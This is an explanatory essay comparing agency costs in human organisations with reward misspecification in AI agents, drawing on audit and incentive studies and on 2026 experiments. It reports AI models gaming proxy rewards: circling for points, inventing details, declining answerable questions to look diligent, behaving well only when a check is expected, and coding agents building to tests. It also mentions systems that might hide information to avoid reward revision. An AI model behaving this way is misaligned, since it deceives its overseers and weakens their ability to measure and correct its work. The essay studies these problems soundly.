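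AI agents don't receive wages, but developers choose how hard to train them on a measured score. A language model that has learned to follow instructions will usually make some attempt to write readable code when asked, without any further reward for it. That attempt is the nearest equivalent to the contractor's unpaid effort, and heavy training on test results could displace it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The developer may need to reward speed less than it could, so that the unreliable reward for cooperative driving still has an effect. In some cases, the developer should not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

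### Protecting the unmeasured work

A principal can also remove whatever competes for the agent's attention. Holmström and Milgrom compare a salesperson on commission with a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to selling, so the employer can safely allow some personal business during working hours. The bureaucrat has no such incentive, so the employer does better to impose strict rules on personal business.

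Such rules will sometimes ban activities that are worthwhile in moderation. Suppose an hour of work is worth $20 to the employer, and a private errand is worth $50 to the employee if it takes one hour. If allowed to run the errand, the employee would spend four hours on it and gain $70, while the employer would lose $80 of work. If the employer can ban the errand but can't limit its length, the ban is better. The same argument favours narrow permissions for AI agents whose main work is hard to score, because it is then harder to use rewards to discourage them from doing other things.

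Another option is to divide the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that a principal with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The principal can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. This is easier with AI than with people, since a firm can run a separate model for each job. But it works only if the tasks can be separated. Writing readable code and writing code that passes the tests, for example, can't be, because the same code has to do both. A second model can review or rewrite that code, but it can't produce the readability independently.

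Human judgement can cover some of what a score leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a car repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs, which encouraged them to mislead customers about which repairs were necessary. A manager who knew the mechanics could base bonuses partly on honesty, but the shop might then refuse to pay a promised bonus, because a court can't easily verify a manager's opinion. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that better objective measures can sometimes justify giving more weight to subjective ones. Better measurement makes the firm's continuing relationship with the worker more valuable, so the firm is less tempted to break its promise. With AI, the bigger difficulty is that people judge what they can see. If a reviewer rates code by how tidy it looks, the rating becomes another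 proxy for the quality of the work.

Some evidence from firms fits Holmström and Milgrom's account. When they wrote, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept what remained, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for current sales needn't lead to neglect, but a salaried manager with the same reward might let the restaurant decline. Other explanations are possible, such as differences between the people who choose each job. Prendergast (1999) gives the broader prediction that explicit performance pay will be absent from jobs in which workers have many ways to shift their effort.

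### What makes a measure useful

A measure may also respond to actions that contribute nothing. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that reward something other than the principal's actual objective generally fall short of the best possible outcome, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. The shortfall is smaller when actions that raise the measure also tend to advance the objective.

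Suppose the firm that uses AI agents to check supplier contracts scores the agents' summaries. An agent can read annexes, which is worth $100 to the firm per unit of effort, or pad its summaries, which is worth nothing. Effort *e* on either activity costs $50*e²*. If the firm could reward reading directly, the agent would put one unit of effort into reading, for a net gain of $50.

Now suppose the firm has to reward points on a score instead:

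- **A fairly good score** gives three points for a unit of reading and one for a unit of padding. The best reward is $30 a point, and the net gain is $45.
- **A bad score** gives one point for reading and three for padding. The best reward is only $10 a point, and the net gain is $5. At $30 a point, the agent pads so much that the firm loses $15 overall.

A principal with a bad measure should therefore offer only a weak incentive based on it. Offering none would be better than copying the $30 rate used by a principal with a good measure.

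Historical data can easily mislead a firm about which kind of score it has. Clerks who read carefully may have written longer summaries when they had no reason to pad them, but that correlation doesn't show how an agent will behave once the firm rewards length. The firm needs to know what else could raise the score and how much effort that would take.

### Contracts and reward functions with gaps

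Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect these problems to the economics of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, which real contracts almost never do. Even a seemingly clear agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

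A reward function, the rule that assigns a value to an AI system's behaviour in training, can have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such failures are a routine result of delegation, for reasons that closely match those in contract law:

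| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties didn't foresee a situation | The designers didn't foresee a side effect |
| Writing more clauses would cost too much | Designing a fuller reward would cost too much |
| A court couldn't verify the behaviour | No known training method can instil the behaviour |
| The parties expect to renegotiate, or to let a court decide | The designers expect to revise the reward, or to let someone else complete it |

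The analogy is weaker for motives, because designers choose an AI system's reward. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that conflict arises because nobody can specify an AI agent's objective completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the designer and the system as sharing a goal in principle. But once training has begun with an imperfect reward, the system may score well on that reward while serving the designer poorly. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and think the idea applies to ordinary AI systems. More speculatively, they consider advanced systems that might withhold information to stop people from revising the reward.

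Human contracts work despite their gaps because people share norms and institutions that fill many of them. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and the contract doesn't mention the vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it because if she broke it, a court might make her pay, she might lose her reputation, or she might feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

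Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contained urgent medical equipment, nobody would mind the broken vase, unless it were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would harm them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems draw on norms from outside their designed rewards. The system would have to predict which actions a community would consider wrong in a particular situation, and also weigh that against taking them.

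Language models are probably much better at predicting what people take to be implied than the robots Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagined, because the models learn from huge amounts of human writing. An agent that marks a contract "complete" may well be able to explain that the word implies having read the annexes. But it may not act on that knowledge, because training on a score that ignores annexes gives it no reason to.

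### When an incomplete goal costs without limit

In the software example, the worst outcome is a worthless program, so the firm can lose at most 10. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an incomplete proxy can sometimes do much more damage.

In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*, and gradually raises the proxy as far as possible. Only some combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value.

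In their example, a system recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can measure only the first two well enough to include them in the proxy. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the system can still raise the proxy by trading further. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of about 14.1.

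The designers lose value here even though total value is just the sum of the four attributes. The trade-off gets worse as the system raises revenue, since going from 1 to 2 uses up 3 units of the constraint, while going from 6 to 7 uses up 13. Moving effort between the two piles of invoices was harmless because each unit taken from one pile always did the same amount of good in the other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its floor. Otherwise the robot could still exchange a little of that attribute for a higher score. Their main theorem gives a condition under which this can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. The condition is that for every level of value, however low, the set of possible states of the world at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any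 direction, the result is either impossible or unacceptable. Under this condition, for any chosen level of value, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person down to that level or below, provided that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough.

The loss can grow without limit. Suppose the value is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 2,048, and both attributes start at 10. The robot's proxy is *x*, which can approach 11 but never reach it. As *x* gets closer to 11, the constraint forces *y*, and therefore the total value, down without limit.

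| *x* (in the proxy) | *y* (left out) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10.9 | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| 10.99 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 10.999 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 10.9999 | −2.8 | 8.2 |

The robot gives up more and more *y* for gains in *x* that hardly matter. If *y* has no lower limit, neither does the total.

The loss stays bounded only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, and some failures offer more protection than others. A high enough floor always limits the damage. The floor is fairly high if the worst possible result is worthless code. A program that deletes customers' records can be far worse than worthless, so denying it permission to delete them raises the floor. Stopping the optimisation early also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard. The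 training runs mentioned earlier, in which scores kept rising after quality levelled off, resemble at most the beginning of the decline in the table.

A constant trade-off, as with the invoices, breaks the compactness condition. A wasteful robot could still do harm, but a large loss is no longer guaranteed, because under some proxies and paths the person's outcome never falls below a certain level.

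Finally, a proxy that includes everything the person values can still fail if it also rewards things the person values only as means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give even a small reward for an intermediate step towards a goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system must then wait a thousand steps, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If remaining at the intermediate stage earns 5 points a step, a system that maximises its average score will stay there and never reach the goal.

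### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine one remedy, which is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy also values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list. The restriction can also prevent improvement. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 makes it impossible to raise the sum of revenue and engagement, so the total stays at 16 when it could be 20.

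In the other remedy, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals or switches the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person had time to react. The only safe choice is to switch that robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

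With an efficient robot, the person should choose the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the extra value from a small increase in an attribute, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so they are the right proxy for a while and the total rises towards 20. When all four attributes are at 5, they are equally sensitive, and the person has to stop the system or change the proxy.

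This method guarantees improvement only while the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. It also may not reach the best possible state. Combining the two remedies does reach that state if each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last and uses up at least as much of the constraint. At each stage, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed. Starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, raising the total to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement, raising the total to 20.

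The combined method is hard to carry out. The designers left well-being out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it, but they must now judge at every stage how much it matters compared with revenue. They can use a ranking to choose which two attributes to trade, but the proxy must also value those two correctly, or the robot will trade too much or too little. That may still be easier than writing a complete reward, because each proxy covers only two attributes. The designers also need a robot that can leave the other attributes unchanged and will let them replace its proxy.

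## How large agency costs are in human organisations

To measure an agency loss, researchers need to know what the agent would have done if it had shared the principal's aims. They can't observe that directly, so the best studies use a substitute, such as how the same people behave when they work for themselves.

### Losses under ordinary oversight

Estate agents allow that comparison because they sell their own houses as well as their clients'. An American agent who sells a client's house keeps about 1.5% of the price after paying his firm, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If waiting another week would raise the price by $10,000, the agent would do the extra work for $150, whereas he would keep the whole gain if the house were his own. He therefore has good reason to recommend that a client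 accept the current offer, and the client usually knows too little about the market to object.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied about 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 in which real estate agents sold their own homes. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, the price difference is $11,100, of which a hired agent would have received $167. Most of the client's loss goes to the buyer through the lower price.

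The 3.7% estimate is probably in the upper half of the plausible range. Levitt and Syverson controlled for location, characteristics and condition, but agents' houses may be better in ways the listings don't record. Agents may also be more patient sellers, and some clients would rather accept a lower price and move ten days sooner.

Another way to find the benchmark is to change how a firm pays its workers. In the mid-1990s, the American windscreen company Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Edward Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people fitting more windscreens. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, since piece rates attract fast workers and encourage them to stay. Counting only the increase from the same people, installers had produced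 about 18% less on hourly pay than they later did on piece rates.

That 18% is an overestimate of the agency cost, because harder work is a burden on the installers and Safelite had to pay them more for it. Safelite also didn't keep a randomly chosen group of installers on hourly pay for comparison. And fitted windscreens are easy to count, so the result is weak evidence about jobs in which the firm can measure only part of the work.

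Company managers are harder to study, because nobody can watch the same manager run the same company with and without a conflict of interest. Economists instead make structural estimates, in which they model the manager's choices and work out how large the conflict must be for the model to reproduce what companies do. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012), in *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics*, based their estimate on borrowing. Interest payments take cash out of a manager's reach, so a manager who benefits from spare cash will borrow less than shareholders would like. They found that agency costs averaging 1.5% of the value of a company's shares were enough to explain why companies borrow so little.

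For a company worth $10 billion, that is $150 million. But the estimate depends on the model being right about why companies avoid debt. It also leaves out most of what Jensen and Meckling worried about, such as the profitable ventures that a comfortable manager never looks for.

A larger and more widely circulated figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Report to the Nations*, published every two years, put the typical organisation's loss to fraud at 5% of revenue in every edition from 2012 to 2024. The association asks its members for their best estimate, and they can't have counted frauds that nobody discovered. They also work in organisations that suspect fraud, which probably makes fraud look more common to them than it is. Because the estimate has stayed at 5% for more than a decade, it looks more like a shared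 professional belief than a measurement. Even if it were accurate, it would cover only fraud, so it would miss agency costs like those of the estate agents and the Safelite installers, who did nothing fraudulent.

### What stronger oversight changes

None of these figures shows how much loss better monitoring would prevent. To estimate that, a study would have to vary the monitoring and measure the loss in a way that doesn't depend on what the monitors catch.

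Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did both in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The villages received an average of about $8,900 each from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. In the other 325, the government kept its usual audit rate of about 4%.

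To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away and some gravel sinks between the rocks, so his team also built four short test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, to work out how much material normally disappears.

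The share of spending on the main items in the road that went missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual odds of an audit and 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. This 8.5-point drop is a little uncertain, and one analysis cuts it to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When culverts, retaining walls and similar structures are included, the drop is about nine points under every method. The percentages themselves are less reliable than the difference between them, because they depend on the test roads.

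The threat of the audit seems to have reduced losses. They fell just as much in villages that the auditors visited only after the road was finished, when it was too late to correct anything.

The audits also show how monitoring cost and residual loss trade off. An audit cost $335, plus $31 worth of villagers' time at meetings, and reduced theft by $468. Counted as money alone, the total agency cost fell by only about $100 a village, because nearly four-fifths of what the audits saved was spent on auditing. But a road with less rock in it wears out sooner. Using a World Bank evaluation, Olken estimated that each dollar of stolen materials cost villagers $3.41 in lost use of the road. His fuller accounts look like this:

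| Effect of making an audit certain | Dollars per village |
|---|---|
| Longer-lasting road | +1,165 |
| Wages that reach the workers | +86 |
| Other project spending | −37 |
| Money officials no longer take | −468 |
| Cost of the audit | −335 |
| Economic cost of raising the taxes to pay for it | −134 |
| Villagers' time | −31 |
| Net gain (after rounding) | +245 |

The fourth row counts the officials' lost income as a cost to society, because the officials are part of society too. A principal who cares only about the road and the workers would leave out this loss and put the gain at more than $700.

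Monitoring by villagers worked less well. In some villages, Olken had hundreds of invitations sent out for the meetings where officials account for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, which made up most of the budget, didn't fall at all. This is probably because a worker cheated of his pay has a strong personal interest in speaking up, while a thin layer of gravel harms each villager only a little. Anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads, who were part of the village government, apparently gave them to people likely to comment favourably.

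One form of oversight can also weaken another. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but the effect disappeared where there was one. They argue that people put less effort into checking officials when they expect a competent auditor to do it. If so, a principal can't estimate the benefit of using two checks together by adding up the benefits of each alone.

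### Checks without consequences

Losses fall as oversight gets stronger, but how far they fall depends on what happens to an agent who is caught. The clearest evidence comes from *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011), which studied teachers at small schools run by the charity Seva Mandir in rural Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent. Before the experiment, teachers were absent 44% of the time. The charity scolded frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them, but dismissed nobody during the study.

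In 57 randomly chosen schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a student photographed the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten counted days and 50 rupees for each further day, while teachers in the 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees. Over 30 months of unannounced visits, the teacher absence rate was 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others.

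The camera schools had both better monitoring and a new pay rule, and no school had only one of them. Duflo and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing attendance at the end of one month with the start of the next. A teacher who has attended only five days by the 21st can't reach the threshold, so turning up brings no extra money until the next month begins, though the camera keeps recording. Attendance among such teachers jumped when the new month began, but not among teachers who had already passed ten days.

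They also built a model of how teachers decide each day whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred versions predicted roughly the attendance seen in the comparison schools, which suggests that the cameras alone had little effect. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how teachers differ from one another. The simplest version predicted 1.3 days of work a month without the bonus, but teachers in the comparison schools worked about 13. The end-of-month evidence is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions.

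In Indonesia, the audits would probably have achieved more if detection had led to punishment more often. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but the problems were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or tenders submitted orally. Villages with better-kept records tended to have less money missing, but procedural problems would rarely support a prosecution. Auditing every project therefore fell far short of punishing every theft, and in the deterrence model the effect depends on the chance of a penalty. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose from a public reading of the auditors' findings, Olken estimated that guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

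### How much agents differ

An average loss can come from everybody taking a little or a few people taking a lot. A field experiment at an American telephone fundraising company suggests that people given the same opportunity behave differently. Callers were paid more for each pledge they reported, which gave them a reason to invent some, and the company caught false reports by phoning the supposed donors back. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied the rate of monitoring. A significant fraction of callers cheated more when monitoring was weaker, as the deterrence model predicts. A substantial proportion didn't respond at all, and callers' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them. The study covers one easily checked form of dishonesty in one company, so it is better evidence of how workers differ than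 of how large the loss is.

The Indian teachers differed just as much. In the comparison schools, almost a quarter of teachers were missing on more than half of the visits, even though all of them had the same flat pay and faced the same empty threat of dismissal. In the camera schools, nobody was missing that often, and 47% were present for at least 21 of the 25 visits. The programme raised attendance most among teachers who had scored below the median on a skills test, by 24 percentage points against 15 for the others, and both groups ended up at 78%. Much of the benefit of stronger incentives therefore came from teachers who would otherwise have been absent most.

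The Indonesian data fit this less neatly. Missing spending varied widely between villages, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points around an average of 24, but some of that spread must be measurement error. Audits also reduced losses both in villages with little missing and in those with a lot, so there is no sign of a large honest group that audits left unaffected. Levitt and Syverson's headline figures for estate agents are averages, so they can't settle the matter either.

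Agents probably exploit slack to very different degrees, but we can't conclude that most of them are honest. The share who are honest depends on local custom, what they stand to gain and how others in the same job behave. A firm that measures losses for only a few workers can easily get a misleading average, especially if one of them is in the worst quarter.

### What remains after monitoring improves

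Agency costs can remain large even when every project or working day is checked. Auditing every road project in an Indonesian programme left about 70% of the original loss. In Indian schools, half of the original teacher absence remained after a programme used cameras to monitor attendance and paid teachers by the days they attended.

Some of the remaining absences aren't shirking, because teachers fall ill, and a camera can't show whether an absent teacher was sick or working in the fields. The new pay rule also saved the charity 50 rupees for most days missed, so an absence cost it less than before, although the children still lost a day of school.

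In the audited villages, officials gave more of the project's jobs to members of their own families, a practice the auditors didn't check for. Olken reads this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another, but notes that officials under pressure might hire people they trust. If corruption did shift in this way, measuring only missing money overstates the improvement.

The schools showed little sign of this. When a camera school was open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching as a teacher in a comparison school, and after a year its pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. Few teachers found ways around the camera. Duflo and colleagues could compare the photographs with an unannounced visit in 1,337 cases, and only 54 of these involved a teacher who appeared in both photographs but had left in between. Attendance was a good measure here because little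 else about the job competed with it for teachers' effort. Teachers said that they spent little time preparing lessons, so once they were at school, teaching properly took little extra effort.

The rest of the remaining absence persists because reducing it gets steadily more expensive. After the experiment, the charity raised the daily bonus from 50 to 70 rupees, the threshold from ten days to twelve, and the minimum payment. Average attendance rose from 17.16 days a month to 17.39. The preferred versions of the teacher model had predicted between 17.8 and 20.2 days, so even researchers who had studied these teachers closely expected too much from the change. That is a reason to be cautious about their further calculation that a higher threshold and a much larger bonus could bring attendance to about 20 days without raising the wage bill.

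Audits may also have diminishing returns. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost, though he didn't test intermediate rates. He cites the telephone fundraisers as a case where extra monitoring achieved less and less. If he is right, the Indonesian government's best policy would leave even more theft in place than auditing every village did.

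Improvements can also fade. Four years after the cameras arrived, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the comparison schools. The gap had shrunk from 21 points to 11, though the effect was still substantial, and Duflo and colleagues describe it as very long lasting. The road experiment lasted only one year, and Olken warns that villages that deal with the same auditors repeatedly may learn how to bribe them.

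### The relationships that never form

All of these studies have a selection problem, because they measure losses only in relationships that exist. If a principal expects an agent to waste or take more than the benefit of delegating, the principal won't delegate, and the work left undone won't appear in the data.

Suppose ten firms could each make $20 by delegating a task to a perfectly obedient agent. With real agents, the agency costs would be $2, $6, $10, $14 and $18 at the first five firms, and more than $20 at the others, so only the first five delegate. A researcher who studies those five will find $50 of losses. But the other five firms have each given up $20, so the full cost of imperfect agents is $150, and the researcher has missed two-thirds of it.

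Better monitoring can even increase the visible losses. If a new auditing tool cuts the agency cost at the sixth firm from $22 to $19, the firm starts to delegate. The researcher now finds $69 of losses instead of $50, although the full cost has fallen from $150 to $149. Visible losses can therefore rise as oversight improves, if principals respond by trusting agents with riskier work.

The real cases show signs of this. The Indonesian programme paid villages in three instalments and released each of the last two only after a public meeting had approved the accounts. Without such precautions, the lender might not have financed the roads. In the Indian case, Duflo and colleagues note that absent teachers are politically powerful and hard to discipline, and that many governments have responded by hiring others on short contracts. Homeowners who distrust estate agents can sell their houses themselves,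 and the Chicago data don't include the time they spend on it. The studies also don't cover agents who could turn on their principals, as the agents of trading companies and armies sometimes could.

A different kind of selection pushes the measured figures upwards, because researchers tend to run experiments where someone already suspects a serious problem. Teachers at Seva Mandir's schools were absent 44% of the time before the cameras were introduced, but a national survey of Indian teachers found an absence rate of 24%. As reference points for AI agents, these percentages may therefore be too high for a typical existing relationship, even though they leave out the work that nobody dared to delegate.

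## What has been measured in AI agents

Researchers who study people often have to find a comparison that already exists, such as between estate agents' sales of their own houses and their sales of clients' houses. Researchers who study AI agents can create a comparison by giving the same model the same task many times and changing one thing. The experiments of 2026 show fairly well what agents do wrong, but most leave more doubt about whether the cause is inability, a trained habit or a strategic choice.

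### Telling inability from misalignment

To find out why its agents skip annexes, a firm can give them the same contracts with different instructions. The table shows invented numbers of unread annexes per hundred contracts.

| Why the agent skips annexes | Usual instructions | Reminder that annexes matter | Warning that someone will check the annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't read the scans | 4 | 4 | 4 |
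| It has a habit of skipping them | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It skips them when it expects no check | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If an agent's work improves only when it expects a check, that suggests a strategic choice. The firm also needs to test a reminder without a check, because the agent can learn from a warning what the firm cares about. Without that comparison, the firm could mistake a careless agent for a calculating one.

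A habit that persists despite both the reminder and the warning would look like inability. The firm can tell the two apart by asking for only the renewal date in the annex, since an agent that gives the right date can read the scan.

The firm needs about 1,100 contracts in each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate, which is feasible with software but not with clerks. A harder problem is that an agent may suspect it is being tested, whatever its instructions are. If it then behaves well in every condition, the firm will find nothing.

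An agent that can't read a scan can still say so, and the firm should therefore score the agent's report separately from its work.

### Habits that follow the reward

The clearest evidence of trained habits comes from the rent-seeking experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained the same small language models against different proxies. Each proxy was a reward model, which learns to score answers from pairs of better and worse ones. The researchers used the average score from two larger reward models as a "gold" reward to represent true quality. They ranked the proxies' training pairs by this gold reward, so the proxies were imperfect copies of it.

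Both scores use a common scale, on which one unit is a standard deviation among the answers that the models gave before this training. If *z_p* is an answer's proxy score and *z_g* its gold score, the answer's rent is

*ρ = z_p − z_g*.

The capture index is the share of the improvement in the proxy score that the gold score doesn't support:

*CI = 1 − Δz_g/Δz_p*.

If training raises the proxy score by 2 units and the gold score by 1.2, the capture index is 40%. An index of zero means the whole gain is real, and an index above 100% means quality fell.

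The models came from three openly available families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. In the main runs, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model against a reward model from each of those two families, three times per pairing. They gave the Qwen reward model less data so that the two reward models were equally accurate, at just under 80%.

They then asked the models ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest reply to a question about a made-up item is that the model can't verify the item.

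| Model | Reward model | Capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before this training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
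| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score was rent. In the first run that paired Qwen with Qwen, quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. In the main runs, quality fell by at most 0.1 units from its peak. Wang and colleagues say the drop was small because a training penalty kept each model close to its original behaviour.

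The average obscures a severe loss on factual questions. The Llama model trained against the Llama reward model almost stopped answering them, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. That reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, while the Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, and neither checked facts.

This habit comes from training rather than inability, since the same starting model acquired opposite faults under different reward models. The Llama model had answered 35% of the questions correctly before this training, so it had probably learned to avoid answering rather than forgotten nearly everything it knew.

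Both models already invented details most of the time, so the fabrication figures are less dramatic than they look. Training against the Qwen reward model made the problem somewhat worse. Training against the Llama reward model largely removed it, but did so by teaching models to give up on questions they could have answered.

By contrast, flattery hardly changed. The models often adopted a wrong answer that a user suggested, but neither reward model raised or lowered their scores for doing so. Developers may therefore be able to predict which faults will grow by examining what their proxy rewards.

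### Frequent and rare audits in training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether audits during training reduce rent. They audited each answer with probability *p*. An unaudited answer earned its proxy score, while an audited answer earned

*z_g − F × max(0, ρ − τ)*,

where *F* is the size of the fine and *τ* is a tolerance, set so that 90% of the original model's answers fell below it. With *F* at 50, an answer whose rent exceeded the tolerance by half a unit lost 25 units. With *F* at 5, it lost 2.5.

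They kept *pF* at 1, so the expected fine was the same whether audits were rare with large fines or frequent with small ones. In the simplest deterrence model, these policies should all work equally well. The win rate below is how often judges from another model family preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Share of answers audited | Fine (*F*) | Win rate | Capture index |
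|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| All | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better. The win rate rose by about 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came from raising the frequency from 2% to 5%, and quadrupling it from there added only half a point.

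The rare audits halved the capture index but barely improved the answers, so a fall in rent doesn't guarantee better work. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the weak improvement to the huge fines, which let a few fined answers dominate each update to the model. This supports the earlier argument against rare, enormous penalties in training.

More frequent audits also bring more of the gold score into the reward, which could improve answers without any deterrence. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate without a fine, and the win rate was 68.0%, compared with 70.9% with the fine. The fine seems to matter at that rate, but they didn't repeat the comparison at 20%.

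Another policy audited the answers on which two reward models disagreed most. It achieved a win rate of 73.1%, but it audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, and it was no more efficient per audit than choosing at random. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance. Even a clear pattern of this kind wouldn't show planning, because training strengthens whatever answers happen to escape the fine and can produce habits that look strategic.

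These models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves), far fewer than the agents that firms rent. They wrote single replies in English and didn't carry out long tasks with tools. The audits covered only the Qwen model paired with the Qwen reward model. The gold reward is also a proxy, though two independent judges agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

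Larger models show at least one of the same habits. Wang and colleagues examined three published series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that structured formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained the models on preferences. Formatting had also accounted for the most rent under the Qwen reward model, but this increase doesn't show how much rent the larger models obtain.

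Developers with better reward models may have a smaller problem. In a test where Wang and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers instead of training a model, the capture index was 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% with those trained on 80,000. Because the index is a share of the gain in the score, a firm can't multiply its AI spending by 41% to find its agency cost. The rest of the gain is real, and the model was already useful before it.

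### Coding agents that build for the tests

A coding agent can have the same incentive within a single job if it can run the tests itself. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. They wanted a library, a package of code that other programmers could use in their own applications. The agents had the working original, so there was little doubt about how the new table should behave.

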